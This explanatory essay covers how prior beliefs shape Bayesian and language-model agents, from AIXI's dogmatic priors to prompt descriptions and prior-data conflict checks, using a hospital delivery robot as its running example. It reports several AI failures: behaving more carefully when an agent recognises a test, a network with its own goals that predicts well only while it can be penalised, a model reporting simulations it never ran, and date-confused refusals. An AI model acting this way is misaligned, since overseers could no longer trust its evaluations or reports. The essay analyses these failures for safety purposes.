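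Experience on the ramp can't reduce this fear. While the robot follows the policy, the feared environment and the ordinary prior give identical probabilities to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. The robot's forecasts remain as good as those of a robot with the ordinary prior, and they still satisfy the guarantee for prediction, which concerns the observations an agent actually receives. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but it doesn't generally learn what other actions would have led to.

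This is also why a small positive credence in the truth may not be enough. Simchowitz and colleagues mention an informal argument that it is enough over long horizons, because Bayesian algorithms should eventually find the best policy. That is plausible for a robot that uses Thompson sampling to choose between two routes, because it never entirely stops trying either one. But AIXI gives less weight to later rewards, so it may never judge an experiment worthwhile.

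### Whether such priors are contrived

A natural objection is that nobody would install a prior with a 95 per cent credence in eternal punishment. Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages behind their examples are unnatural. They consider excluding such languages by choosing a reference language and requiring short translation programs between it and the language that defines the prior.

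Requiring short translations to and from a reference language would exclude the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because running the reference language would take m extra bits. The requirement works much less well against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.05, running the reference language takes only 5 extra bits. Translation the other way requires a description of the policy, but "always take the ramp" is a short description. The designer also has to choose the reference language, which raises the original problem again.

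A designer could also create a dogmatic prior by accident. Suppose the robot practises in a simulator that ends the episode, with no further reward, whenever it leaves a marked lane, perhaps only because the programmer wanted to save computing time. A robot that learns its prior from that simulator will expect every departure from the lane to be disastrous, and in the hospital it will never test that expectation. The theorem is contrived in its generality, since it covers every universal prior and almost any policy, but one bad combination of prior and policy is enough to cause the problem in a real robot.

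The problem does not depend on a universal prior either. Leike and Hutter note that Bayesian reinforcement learners are generally vulnerable if someone can reweight their priors freely. The main exception is an agent that can always recover from its mistakes and looks further and further ahead over time. Some of the penalties an agent avoids are also real. A robot that has never driven down the stairs has no experience showing that doing so would destroy it, but it is still right to avoid them.

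### Added exploration and optimism

The simplest remedy is to make the robot take the new corridor on one trip in a hundred, whatever its prior. If the corridor succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a robot with Beta(1,19) will prefer it after about 2,300 trips, or 58 days. If it succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, the trials lose about 45 deliveries in every 10,000 trips indefinitely. Thompson sampling with a weak prior loses fewer because it tries a failing route less and less often. But scheduled trials work even if the prior excludes the true success rate, provided that the success rates are steady and the robot compares simple tallies of each route's results.

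For general environments, Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, a method by Tor Lattimore that adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent. Whichever universal prior the agent starts from, the gap between its expected future reward and the best it could achieve from its current situation shrinks to zero on average over time, provided the prior gives the true environment positive probability.

An agent can satisfy the guarantee without doing well. If it falls into a trap where no action does any good, its policy is as good as any other and so counts as optimal. An example is a robot stuck at the bottom of the stairs with a broken wheel. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take some actions that it already expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

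An optimistic agent explores by assuming the best about what it doesn't know. The robot could, for example, judge each route by the highest success rate in its central 90 per cent range. For Beta(1,3), that rate is 63 per cent, which is above the usual route's 50 per cent, so the robot tries the corridor. For Beta(1,19), it is only 15 per cent and the robot still refuses, so this kind of optimism doesn't overcome a strong bad prior.

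A bolder version ignores the weights. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent, designed by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, that considers a finite set of possible environments and chooses the policy with the best result in any of them. This robot would try the corridor if even one environment in the set made it attractive. Environments outside the set don't affect its choice, however good they are. The robot would also treat a wet floor as a fast route until it had evidence against it, which is dangerous because one fall might break it.

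### Deferring to a mentor

A person can get the robot out of the trap by choosing for it. If a porter sends it down the new corridor 23 times, the robot sees the results and then chooses the corridor itself. The porter can also avoid sending it down the stairs, whereas random exploration might send it down them.

A mentor's choices may still leave out what the robot most needs to learn. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, give the example of two doors, one hiding gold (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (a reward of −100). An agent can first listen for the tiger, which reduces its reward by 1. The expert already knows where the tiger is, so she opens the door with the gold without listening. An agent that copies her sees only that she opens each door half the time. Ignoring any discount for delay, it gets −45 on average if it does the same,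 while an agent that listens first gets 9 if listening is perfectly reliable.

In the hospital, a nurse who has heard by phone that the lift is out of order will send the robot to the ramp without checking the lift's display. A robot that copies her never learns to check it. Vuorio and colleagues have the agent infer what the expert values from recorded demonstrations, then plan its own actions, taking into account what it doesn't know. In their tests, the agent gathered information when it needed to. But the demonstrations don't show what the agent gives up by gathering information, so the designer has to supply another prior for that.

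### Pessimism about plausible environments

Cohen and Hutter design a pessimistic agent that has a mentor. The agent ranks environments by posterior probability and selects them from the top until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the policy whose worst result across those environments is best.

Suppose the robot assigns 90 per cent credence to the corridor floor being dry, 8 per cent to it being slippery enough to cause a fall, and 2 per cent to other possibilities. With β at 85 per cent, it considers only the dry floor and goes ahead, but with β at 95 per cent, it also considers the slippery floor and stays away.

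On its own, this robot would explore even less than one with an ordinary prior, so it sometimes lets its mentor, the porter, act. It samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its posteriors, and estimates how well the mentor would do. It defers if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Safe trips chosen by the porter lower the probability the robot gives to the floor being slippery, until it is willing to use the corridor itself.

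Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely ever to cause an event for the first time. The designer doesn't have to describe the event, as long as the agent's hypothesis class can represent it.

Their safety proof uses the same device as the dogmatic prior. For any event that has never happened, they construct an environment identical to the real one, except that reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until then, no evidence can distinguish the two environments. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the second environment and therefore avoids the event. Unlike the dogmatic prior, which protects one arbitrary policy, this approach lets the mentor show the agent that a new action is acceptable by taking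 it.

The required pessimism can be extreme. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the feared environment. If w is one in a thousand, keeping this bound to 1 per cent requires β to be at least 99.999 per cent. If describing the event takes 100 extra bits, and each bit halves the weight, then 1 − β must be smaller than about 10⁻³². A period in which the mentor takes every action can raise the weight of the true environment, but not the ratio between that weight and the feared environment's.

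The theorem also gives no protection against a harmful event that has already happened once, and it counts a harmless new event as something to avoid. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. They also report that in experiments by Chris Gaskett in 2003, extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Both of Cohen and Hutter's main results require the true environment to have positive prior probability, and the performance results require the same of the mentor's actual policy. They argue that the assumption about the environment is harmless if the agent considers every computable environment. But an agent that considers so many can't run on a real computer. One that can run has to consider far fewer, so a designer who uses it in a hospital can't assume that the true environment is among them.

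## Setting the starting beliefs of language-model agents

Suppose the hospital puts a large language model in charge of deliveries. The model reads messages from the wards, chooses which errand comes first, and sends the robot by lift or ramp. Its expectations about lifts come from its training text, so the designer has no pair of numbers like 1 and 19 to change. The designer can instead choose different training text, train the model further, or describe the hospital in the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts work.

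### How a language model comes to have a prior

In pre-training, a developer trains a network to predict each next word in a huge collection of documents, the corpus. The beginning of a document is evidence about the rest. If the first paragraph of a hospital newsletter mentions two broken lifts, the rest is more likely to mention another broken lift than the rest of a random newsletter would be. A network that minimised its average log loss would draw such inferences as a Bayesian would, for the same reason as the network that practised in a million simulated buildings. The frequency of each kind of document in the corpus acts as the prior, and the words so far are the data.

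The same mechanism lets a model learn a new task from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, treat this as inference about a hidden task. A model that reads the results of 20 lift trips can predict the result of the next. Its parameters don't change, so it loses what it learned when those results drop out of the prompt and starts the next conversation with its old prior.

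A language model's "beliefs" need a definition, because the model has no list of hypotheses with credences attached. *BASIL* (2025) uses the word for the probability estimates a model gives when asked. A researcher can also read the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or count how often it chooses an action. These measures can differ, so a designer has to choose which one to fit to the evidence.

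### Whether models update as Bayes' rule requires

If trips are independent, their order shouldn't matter, so six outages in 20 trips turn Beta(1,19) into Beta(7,33) whichever trips had them. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, report, however, that a language model's predictions often change when the same examples appear in a different order. They trace the effect to the part of the network that encodes each word's position. They also show that averaging the predictions over several orders reduces the expected log loss. If one order gives an outage a probability of 10 per cent and another gives 30, a designer can expect a lower log loss from using 20 than from picking one of the two at random.

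An agent also must not expect its own credence to rise or fall. With Beta(1,19), the robot's estimate goes to 9.5 per cent if the next trip fails and 4.8 per cent if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these average exactly 5 per cent, the current estimate. Most language models are transformers, and *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) applies this test to transformers that had learned to play slot machines. Some performed about as well as Thompson sampling, but most failed the test. Redesigning one network to ignore order didn't help, so sensitivity to order was not the main cause. Good decisions are therefore weak evidence that an agent is updating a prior correctly.

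Language models update a prior on evidence much more accurately when they can reason at length before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models an invented world with eight classes of protein, a prior over the classes, and the probability of every experimental result. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct class was more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, recent models calculated the posterior almost exactly. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed to simulate but reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python code, it matched the ideal Bayesian.

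Filbry and colleagues also asked models for probabilities of related events. For almost every combination of model and rule of probability, more than half of the sets of answers given in separate chats broke the rule. Within a single chat, the failures fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An agent that handles each delivery in a new chat may therefore give inconsistent probabilities. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of an agent's beliefs between conversations. For the lift, the designer could store a and b in a file and have a short program update them.

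Other tests give mixed results. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable models update more consistently. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude came close to the posteriors implied by their own stated priors and likelihoods. But at least 95 per cent of their likelihood ratios were infinite, and an infinite ratio gives a posterior of 1 from any prior above zero, so the task barely tested how the models weigh a prior against evidence. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model dropped a strong prior as soon as it read new evidence and gave a probability of 0.51, where a formal update gave 0.74.

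### A model with a known prior

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary language model's prior is, so it is hard to tell whether the model gives it the right weight. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, by Ruben Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, avoids this problem by using small models trained only on games the experimenters had generated.

In each game, one to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. A locked chest might come with a key and a hammer. Normally, the key works 80 per cent of the time and the hammer never works. But for some chests the rule has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both cases, so one failure doesn't show whether the rule has changed.

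If the rule changes for 5 per cent of chests, the probability that it has changed after k failures is

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

The probability π rises from 5 per cent to 21, 57 and 87 per cent after one, two and three failures. An agent with one attempt left wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) if it uses the key and π if it uses the hammer. The hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.44, which happens after the second failure.

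Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues generated 9 million games from a scripted player who calculates π correctly and switches tools with that probability. They trained networks with 10.7 million parameters on these games, showing each game once. The networks copied the player closely on rules that appeared often in the corpus. On these rules, they were off by less than two percentage points on average and reproduced 95 per cent of the difference in how the player treats reliable and unreliable rules. For rules that appeared in only 900 games, each failure changed the networks' behaviour less than it should have.

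The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more probable. The table shows the probability of choosing the hammer before and after this training.

| Situation | Ideal credence that the rule has changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changes 5% of the time, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| Rule changes 5% of the time, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% |
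| Rule changes 30% of the time, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Each figure moved towards the better choice, even when that meant giving up the familiar key. On new problems, the training closed 74 to 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. But the choices no longer matched the credences, so a designer who wants to infer a model's credence from how often it chooses an action should measure that frequency before reinforcement learning.

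### When reinforcement learning misses the right action

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the agent tries. To see how much this matters, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues added games to the corpus in which a player kept using the key until it had failed four times. When one in 23 of the corpus's decisions after two failures was a switch to the hammer, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When the share was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did. In those 90 runs, training removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability the model had given to the hammer.

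In 191 of 210 runs, the agent learned to switch tools on either all nine test rules (53 runs) or none of them (138 runs). In the other 19, it learned to switch on some of them. In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool on a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure.

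The training method explains much of this. It compares the reward for each attempt at a problem with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from. The researchers therefore estimated how many groups would include at least one attempt that switches and wins. If each attempt does so with probability q, a group of N attempts includes at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Adding these probabilities over all groups gives the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers can calculate before training starts. A run with about 35 expected successful groups had even odds of learning to switch, while a run with 10 had about one chance in ten and a run with 80 about nine in ten.

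Small groups work better than large ones when the number of attempts is fixed. If q is 1 per cent and the budget is 6,400 attempts, groups of 4 give about 63 successful groups and groups of 256 give about 23. The researchers' fitted formula gives the agent about an 81 per cent chance of learning to switch with groups of 4, and about 30 per cent with groups of 256. In their experiments with 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256.

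Allowing four to eight times as many attempts also helped. Fifteen of 20 runs then learned the switch, which none had learned before, almost exactly as predicted from the count. Restarting did not help, because each restart threw away progress. Nine of ten runs succeeded without interruption, but only three of ten did when the researchers divided the same number of attempts among eight fresh starts.

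The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. With a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser, training needed two to three times as many successful groups, although the number of groups remained the best predictor under all twelve changes to the recipe. The largest model had only 85 million parameters, and the experiments covered one kind of conflict and one family of training methods. The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, which had been trained on ordinary text. After one failure, it switched 95 per cent of the time where its prior was weak and 74 per cent where it was strong. They didn't try reinforcement learning on it because it couldn't play whole games reliably enough.

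The count is still useful for the hospital. If a developer trains the delivery agent by rewarding fast deliveries, and the agent almost never tries the ramp when the lift fails to come, training may remove that habit, which the agent needs. The developer can estimate this risk by first counting how often the untrained agent takes the ramp and succeeds.

### Whether a network's implicit prior is a safety problem

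In 2020, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that ordinary neural networks have the wrong implicit prior, and that this is a safety problem. Many functions fit the same training data, and a network's architecture and training method favour some of them over others. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a post based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, illustrates this with photographs of dogs. If every husky in the training set stands on snow, a network may learn to label a picture "husky" whenever the bottom of it is white. A person would think it much more likely that the label refers to the dog.

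Developers can train a model only on questions whose answers people can judge. Christiano worries that on harder questions the model may still answer as a person would, even if it contains the information for a better answer. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains the further risk that training produces a network with goals of its own, which predicts well only while someone can penalise it for mistakes. Christiano attributes both problems to a prior that doesn't capture what people believe.

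His proposal is to search for a set of background assumptions, z, that people find plausible and that also explains the data. As *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* sets it out, one looks for the z that maximises

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here xᵢ is a photograph and yᵢ its label. People judge how plausible z is, and how probable each label is if z is true. There are too many of these judgements for people to make, so models learn to imitate people's judgements. People then use the best z to label a sample of the new photographs, and the developer trains a model on their labels. If z can express uncertainty between hypotheses, the result matches what people would believe after a correct Bayesian update on all the data. In the husky example, both rules fit the training photographs equally well, so the method chooses the rule based on the dog because people find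 it more plausible than the rule based on the snow.

The post calls this more of a research proposal than an algorithm. A z that contained everything a large network can learn might be far too long to read, and searching through long texts is hard. Some knowledge, such as how to recognise a face, may be impossible to put into words. z could instead be a network with notes explaining what its parts do, but the notes could be wrong.

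The last step also depends on a network, whose implicit prior could cause trouble again. Christiano argues that this network labels only the kind of cases it trained on, so it doesn't have to extrapolate. This protects average accuracy but doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that fails disastrously once in 10,000 cases has a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 checks, and a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in the next 10,000 cases. The method also doesn't correct people's own mistakes. If everyone at the hospital wrongly thinks that new lifts never fail, the method will favour that assumption until the data contradict it.

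*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to worry that correct training data may not be enough to produce the intended solution. For a neural network, the posterior weight of a group of similar solutions after n examples is roughly e to the power −(nℓ + λ ln n), where ℓ is the average loss per example and λ measures complexity. A simple solution can therefore outweigh a more accurate one while data are limited. If the simple solution's average loss is 0.01 nats higher but its λ is 10 lower, it has the higher posterior weight until n reaches about 9,100. If the designer intended the accurate solution, correct training data will not be enough to favour it until then. But the argument concerns Bayesian posteriors, and ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the solutions that a posterior favours.

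### What year a model takes it to be

People use a language model for months or years after its training corpus ends. Suppose the corpus ends in December 2023 and people use the model from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. A starting belief that the year is 2023 would fit the corpus well but be wrong on every day the model is used.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this belief in two ways. They asked models for the year, and they also gave them openings such as "In 2021 there" to see whether the next word was more likely to be "was" or "will". The year at which the future and present tenses overtake the past is the year implied by the model's grammar. In 13 models that had only had pre-training, this implied year was within about ten months of the end of the training data on average.

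The stated year came from fine-tuning on example instructions and responses. Before this training, the smaller OLMo2 model's answers averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the question. Afterward, it consistently answered 2023. Shifting all the years in the fine-tuning data by a fixed amount moved the stated year by about the same amount.

They then tried to move both years to a chosen target. The table gives results for two targets. For the first row, they had fine-tuned the model with the year stated in its prompt.

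| Method | Stated year (target 2005) | Implied year (target 2005) | Stated year (target 2041) | Implied year (target 2041) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the year in the prompt | 2005 | 2020 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 2005 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
| Editing parameters for the stated year | 2005 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Editing parameters for the implied year | 2023 | 1999 | 2023 | 2041 |

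Over 351 target years, the prompt set the stated year correctly 94.6 per cent of the time and the implied year 1.7 per cent. The most responsive of the other models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got the stated year right every time and the implied year 53 per cent of the time. An agent that gives the right date when asked may therefore not behave consistently with that date. For example, the agent might read a maintenance entry from last month as a plan. The experiments don't show how often such mistakes affect an agent's decisions.

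A model's mistake about the date can do practical harm. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite 2025 reports by Andrej Karpathy and Simon Willison of models refusing requests because they were confused about the date. Bayes' rule shows how a model could reject good evidence. Suppose it assigns the true year a probability of 0.1 per cent, then sees a news page that is 100 times as probable if that year is correct as if it is wrong. The posterior is only 9 per cent, so the model will probably treat the page as a fake. With a prior of 50 per cent, the same page would raise the probability to 99 per cent. The easiest remedy is to put the date in the prompt and train the model on prompts that contain it. In the smaller OLMo2 model, such training raised the success rate for the stated year from 51 to 95 per cent.

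### Tests and live use

An agent may also behave differently depending on whether it believes it is being tested. If it mistakes a working hospital for a simulation, it might push through a crowded corridor because it expects no real harm. If it recognises a test and is more careful there than elsewhere, the test will make it look safer than it is. Christiano worries about an extreme case, in which a network predicts well only while someone can penalise it.

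Training can easily give an agent the wrong prior here. The agent may make a million simulated deliveries in training and then 99 million real ones. Only 1 per cent of its deliveries are simulated, but training includes no real ones, so it never rewards the agent for expecting a real hospital. Text in the corpus about how people test and use AI systems might help. But all of it describes earlier systems, and it may include far more accounts of dramatic tests than of routine work.

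A truthful statement in the prompt may not help much either. Suppose an agent starts with a 99 per cent credence that it is in a simulation, and its prompt includes the statement that the hospital is real. Suppose also that every real hospital's prompt includes this statement. If half of the simulations include it too, the agent's credence should fall only to 98 per cent. If one simulation in 1,000 includes it, the credence should fall to 9 per cent. So when developers describe tests as real, they give agents less reason to believe the same statement when it is true.

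The designer can reduce the harm by making caution worthwhile even when the agent thinks it is probably in a simulation. If asking a nurse takes one minute and would prevent harm equivalent to a 1,000-minute delay, the agent should ask whenever it thinks the probability that the hospital is real is above 0.1 per cent. An agent that is 98 per cent sure it is in a simulation would still ask. This works only if the agent weighs the delay against the harm in this way, which the designer would have to check separately.

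### Describing the environment in a prompt

The prompt is usually the most convenient place to set a starting belief about a particular hospital. Nguyen and colleagues compare a description, such as a stated outage rate, with demonstrations, such as a log of trips. They measure a description's value by the number of additional demonstrations that would reduce the agent's error by the same amount. This value depends on how specific the description is and how likely it is to apply to the task.

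In one calculation with five unknown quantities, a very specific and fully reliable description was worth about 106 demonstrations. When the description had a 10 per cent chance of concerning the wrong task, it was worth only 4.7 demonstrations, and making it more specific hardly helped. The calculation uses squared error, so occasional large mistakes dominate the average, and an agent without demonstrations can't tell when it is making one. After 100 demonstrations, the same doubtful description was worth another 83.5 demonstrations, because the agent could then check whether it applied.

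They also tested whether language models use this information. The models had to estimate an average from a few numbers, and the prompt described the average with a stated margin of uncertainty. The most specific description should have been as informative as about 35 demonstrations. Without reasoning, no model gained a third of that benefit. With reasoning, four of the six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as well as an ideal Bayesian. When the researchers overstated the uncertainty in the same descriptions, the best models correctly relied on them less.

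Models had more difficulty when descriptions could be false. The researchers made one description in ten irrelevant and stated this risk in the prompt, so a description should have been worth 5 demonstrations on average. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 reached this value, and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached about two thirds of it. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 1.

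The warning in the prompt that its description may be wrong makes a large difference to what an ideal Bayesian would do. Suppose the prompt gives the average as about 500, with a standard deviation of 10, but the true average is 700. The agent sees four numbers that average 700, each drawn with a standard deviation of 60 around the true average. If the agent is certain that the description is correct, it should estimate 520. If the prompt states a 10 per cent chance of error, the agent should reject the description and estimate about 700.

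Training also affects how much an agent relies on its prompt. Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks on descriptions that were irrelevant 10 per cent of the time. When they gave these networks only relevant descriptions and no demonstrations, the networks still discounted them and got just 60 per cent of their possible value. A developer who trains an agent on unreliable prompts can therefore expect it to discount accurate ones too.

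An operator who gives the agent an outage rate for the lift should also state how many observed trips the rate should count as, and the probability that it does not apply to this lift. Together, the rate and these two numbers describe a robust mixture prior. The operator should also include the robot's trip log in the prompt, because the agent needs that evidence to detect an error in the description.

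## Testing a prior before release and monitoring it in use

A designer can get a prior wrong whether she sets it with two numbers, a simulator or a paragraph in a prompt. Before release, she can simulate data from the prior, rerun the robot's decisions under other priors, and test the program that does the updating. Once the robot is at work, she can compare the prior with what happens.

### Simulating data from the prior

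In a prior predictive check, the designer samples from the prior predictive distribution. For the lift, she draws an outage rate from Beta(1,19), simulates 20 trips at that rate, and repeats this 1,000 times. The lift never fails in about 490 of these runs, fails once in about 260, and fails six or more times in about 12. She then asks the lift engineer whether real lifts behave like this. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) recommends deciding beforehand which results would count as extreme, then checking how often the simulations produce them.

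The engineer should look at the simulated logs as well as the totals. In these simulations, the lift works again on the next trip after an outage about 90 per cent of the time. At 40 trips in a twelve-hour day, the next trip comes 18 minutes later. An engineer who knows that most repairs take hours would object immediately, even though the numbers 1 and 19 might have looked fine to her. The problem is that the model assumes trips are independent.

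Simulation helps even more when a prior has many parts. Suppose the robot's manufacturer predicts a building's outage rate from ten yes-or-no features. The prediction starts from a typical rate of 5 per cent, and each feature raises or lowers the log-odds of an outage, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an amount whose prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each of these priors looks modest, but when they are combined, the lift is out of order on more than half of all trips in about 18 per cent of simulated hospitals.

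A prior can also be too narrow. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) suggests viewing simulated data sets as a "flip book", and advises leaving some prior probability for data that are extreme but plausible. Under Beta(10,190), fewer than one in 1,000 simulated runs of 20 trips has six or more outages. An engineer who has serviced a few lifts that bad would reject that prior. The designer can then revise it and simulate again as often as she likes, because, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out, the check doesn't use up any real observations.

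### Rerunning decisions under other priors

A sensitivity analysis shows whether a doubtful choice in the prior affects what the robot does. The designer is fairly sure that the mean should be about 5 per cent, but she chose the strength of 20 imagined trips by rough judgement. With a strength of s, the robot's estimate after 6 outages in 20 trips is

(0.05s + 6)/(s + 20)

The ramp is the better route when the estimated chance of an outage exceeds 20 per cent, which happens if the prior's strength, s, is below about 13. The robot's route on its twenty-first trip therefore depends on a number that the designer can't justify very precisely. After 12 outages in 40 trips, the threshold rises to about 27, so a robot whose prior has a strength of 20 takes the ramp. After one outage in 20 trips, the estimate is 5 per cent whatever the strength.

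Evans and Englert note that one can expect conclusions to be robust to the choice of prior only when the prior and the data do not conflict. A designer who tests sensitivity only on the data she expects will therefore overestimate how robust the agent's conclusions are. She should also test it on some simulated histories that would surprise her.

A change of route may not be serious, since decisions change most easily when the options are nearly equal. Suppose an outage delays the robot by ten minutes and the ramp always takes two minutes longer than a working lift. If the true outage rate is 30 per cent, wrongly choosing the lift adds an average of one minute per trip. The designer can accept that for a day or two if the robot is carrying linen, but if it is carrying urgent medicine, she has reason to get better records before release.

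### Testing the computation

Even a good prior is of little use if the program updates it incorrectly. The arithmetic of Beta(1,19) is simple enough to check by hand, but more complicated models need approximations that can fail without any obvious sign. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes a test for any program that can draw samples from its posterior.

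For the lift, the designer draws a "true" outage rate from the prior and simulates 20 trips at that rate. She gives the program the trips but not the rate, and has it draw 99 rates from its posterior. She counts how many of the 99 fall below the true rate. If the program is correct, the true rate is in effect one more draw from the same posterior, so the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99.

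She repeats this for 1,000 simulated lifts and plots the counts in 50 bins, which gives about 20 per bin, as Talts and colleagues recommend. The shape of the plot helps to identify the error. Too many counts at both ends mean the posteriors are too narrow, as they would be if the program counted every trip twice. A hump in the middle means they are too wide. If the counts pile up at the low end, the program's estimates are too high. A single simulation would show very little, because a correct posterior sometimes misses the true value and a very wide one nearly always includes it.

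Simulation-based calibration tests only the computation, as Talts and colleagues say. It cannot show whether the prior fits the world, because the true rates in the simulation come from that same prior. A correct program with Beta(10,190) will pass even if the lift in the actual hospital fails on 30 per cent of trips, and so will one with a prior on which lifts almost never fail. After a pass, the designer can look for the cause of later surprises in the prior or the model rather than in the code.

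### Testing for conflict between prior and data

Data from real trips allow a different kind of check. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) measure how surprising the observed data are under the prior predictive distribution by adding up the probabilities of all results no more probable than the observed one. A small total means that the prior puts most of its weight on rates that make the data surprising.

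Suppose again that the lift is out on 6 of the first 20 trips. Under both of the designer's informed priors, larger numbers of outages are always less probable, so the total is the probability of six or more. It is about 0.0008 under Beta(10,190) and about 0.012 under Beta(1,19). Under the uniform prior, every number of outages is equally probable, so the total is 1. A sufficiently vague prior can therefore never fail the test, so passing it is not evidence that a prior is good.

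More data will not always make the conflict clearer. If outages continue at 30 per cent, the total under Beta(1,19) settles near 0.001 as trips accumulate, because that prior gives rates above 30 per cent a probability of about 0.001.

Evans and Moshonov insist on checking the sampling model first, which here assumes that trips are independent and the outage rate is steady. Suppose the six outages came on six consecutive trips. There are 38,760 ways to place six outages among 20 trips, and only 15 of them are consecutive. If trips are independent, such a run has a probability of about 1 in 2,600 whatever the outage rate, so no choice of prior can explain it. A single breakdown of less than two hours can explain it, and in that case the designer should correct the independence assumption before blaming the prior.

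For more complicated models, she can simulate trips from the posterior and check whether a feature such as the longest run of outages is similar in the simulated trips and the real log. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) calls this a posterior predictive check.

Even a real conflict may not matter for long, because data eventually outweigh the prior. Evans and Moshonov suggest comparing the robot's conclusions with those from a uniform prior and ignoring the conflict if the difference is too small to matter in practice. If the lift is out on 30 per cent of trips, the most probable rate under Beta(1,19) comes within one percentage point of the uniform prior's 30 per cent after about 520 trips, or 13 days. Under Beta(10,190), this takes about 4,800 trips, or four months.

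### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the designer watches 50 quantities, such as outage rates for lifts and blockage rates for corridors. If she treats any probability below 5 per cent as a failure, the chance of at least one false alarm can be up to 92 per cent even when all 50 priors are correct, assuming the quantities vary independently. Dividing 5 per cent by 50 gives a threshold of 0.1 per cent, which keeps that chance at or below 5 per cent even if the quantities are related.

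At that threshold, six outages in 20 trips count against Beta(10,190) but not Beta(1,19). A threshold this strict also misses real errors. Beta(1,19), for example, would fail the test only if there were at least nine outages in 20 trips.

Two thresholds would be more sensible, because looking at a log is much less disruptive than taking a robot out of service. A threshold of 0.02 produces at most about one false alarm per round of 50 checks, which a person can investigate in a few minutes. Operators could reserve automatic restrictions for results below 0.001. After six outages, someone would then inspect a robot with a Beta(1,19) prior, while a robot with a Beta(10,190) prior would be restricted automatically. A higher threshold is worth the extra false alarms for a quantity whose errors could injure a patient.

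### Monitoring after every trip

The designer will also want to keep checking as trips accumulate. Repeating an ordinary 5 per cent test after each of ten equal batches of data raises the chance of a false alarm from 5 to about 19 per cent. According to *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), the simplest corrections make the test too conservative because they ignore the dependence between successive tests.

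A running monitor avoids this problem by comparing the robot's forecasts with those of a fallback prior. Before each trip, both give a probability that the lift will be out, using only earlier trips. The monitor keeps one number:

M = (probability the fallback gave to all results so far) / (probability the robot gave to them)

*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) uses a ratio of this kind to test whether a proposed correction improves on an existing forecast. The logarithm of the ratio M is the robot's total log loss minus the fallback's. If the robot's forecasts are right, the probability that M ever exceeds 1/α is at most α, however often anyone checks it.

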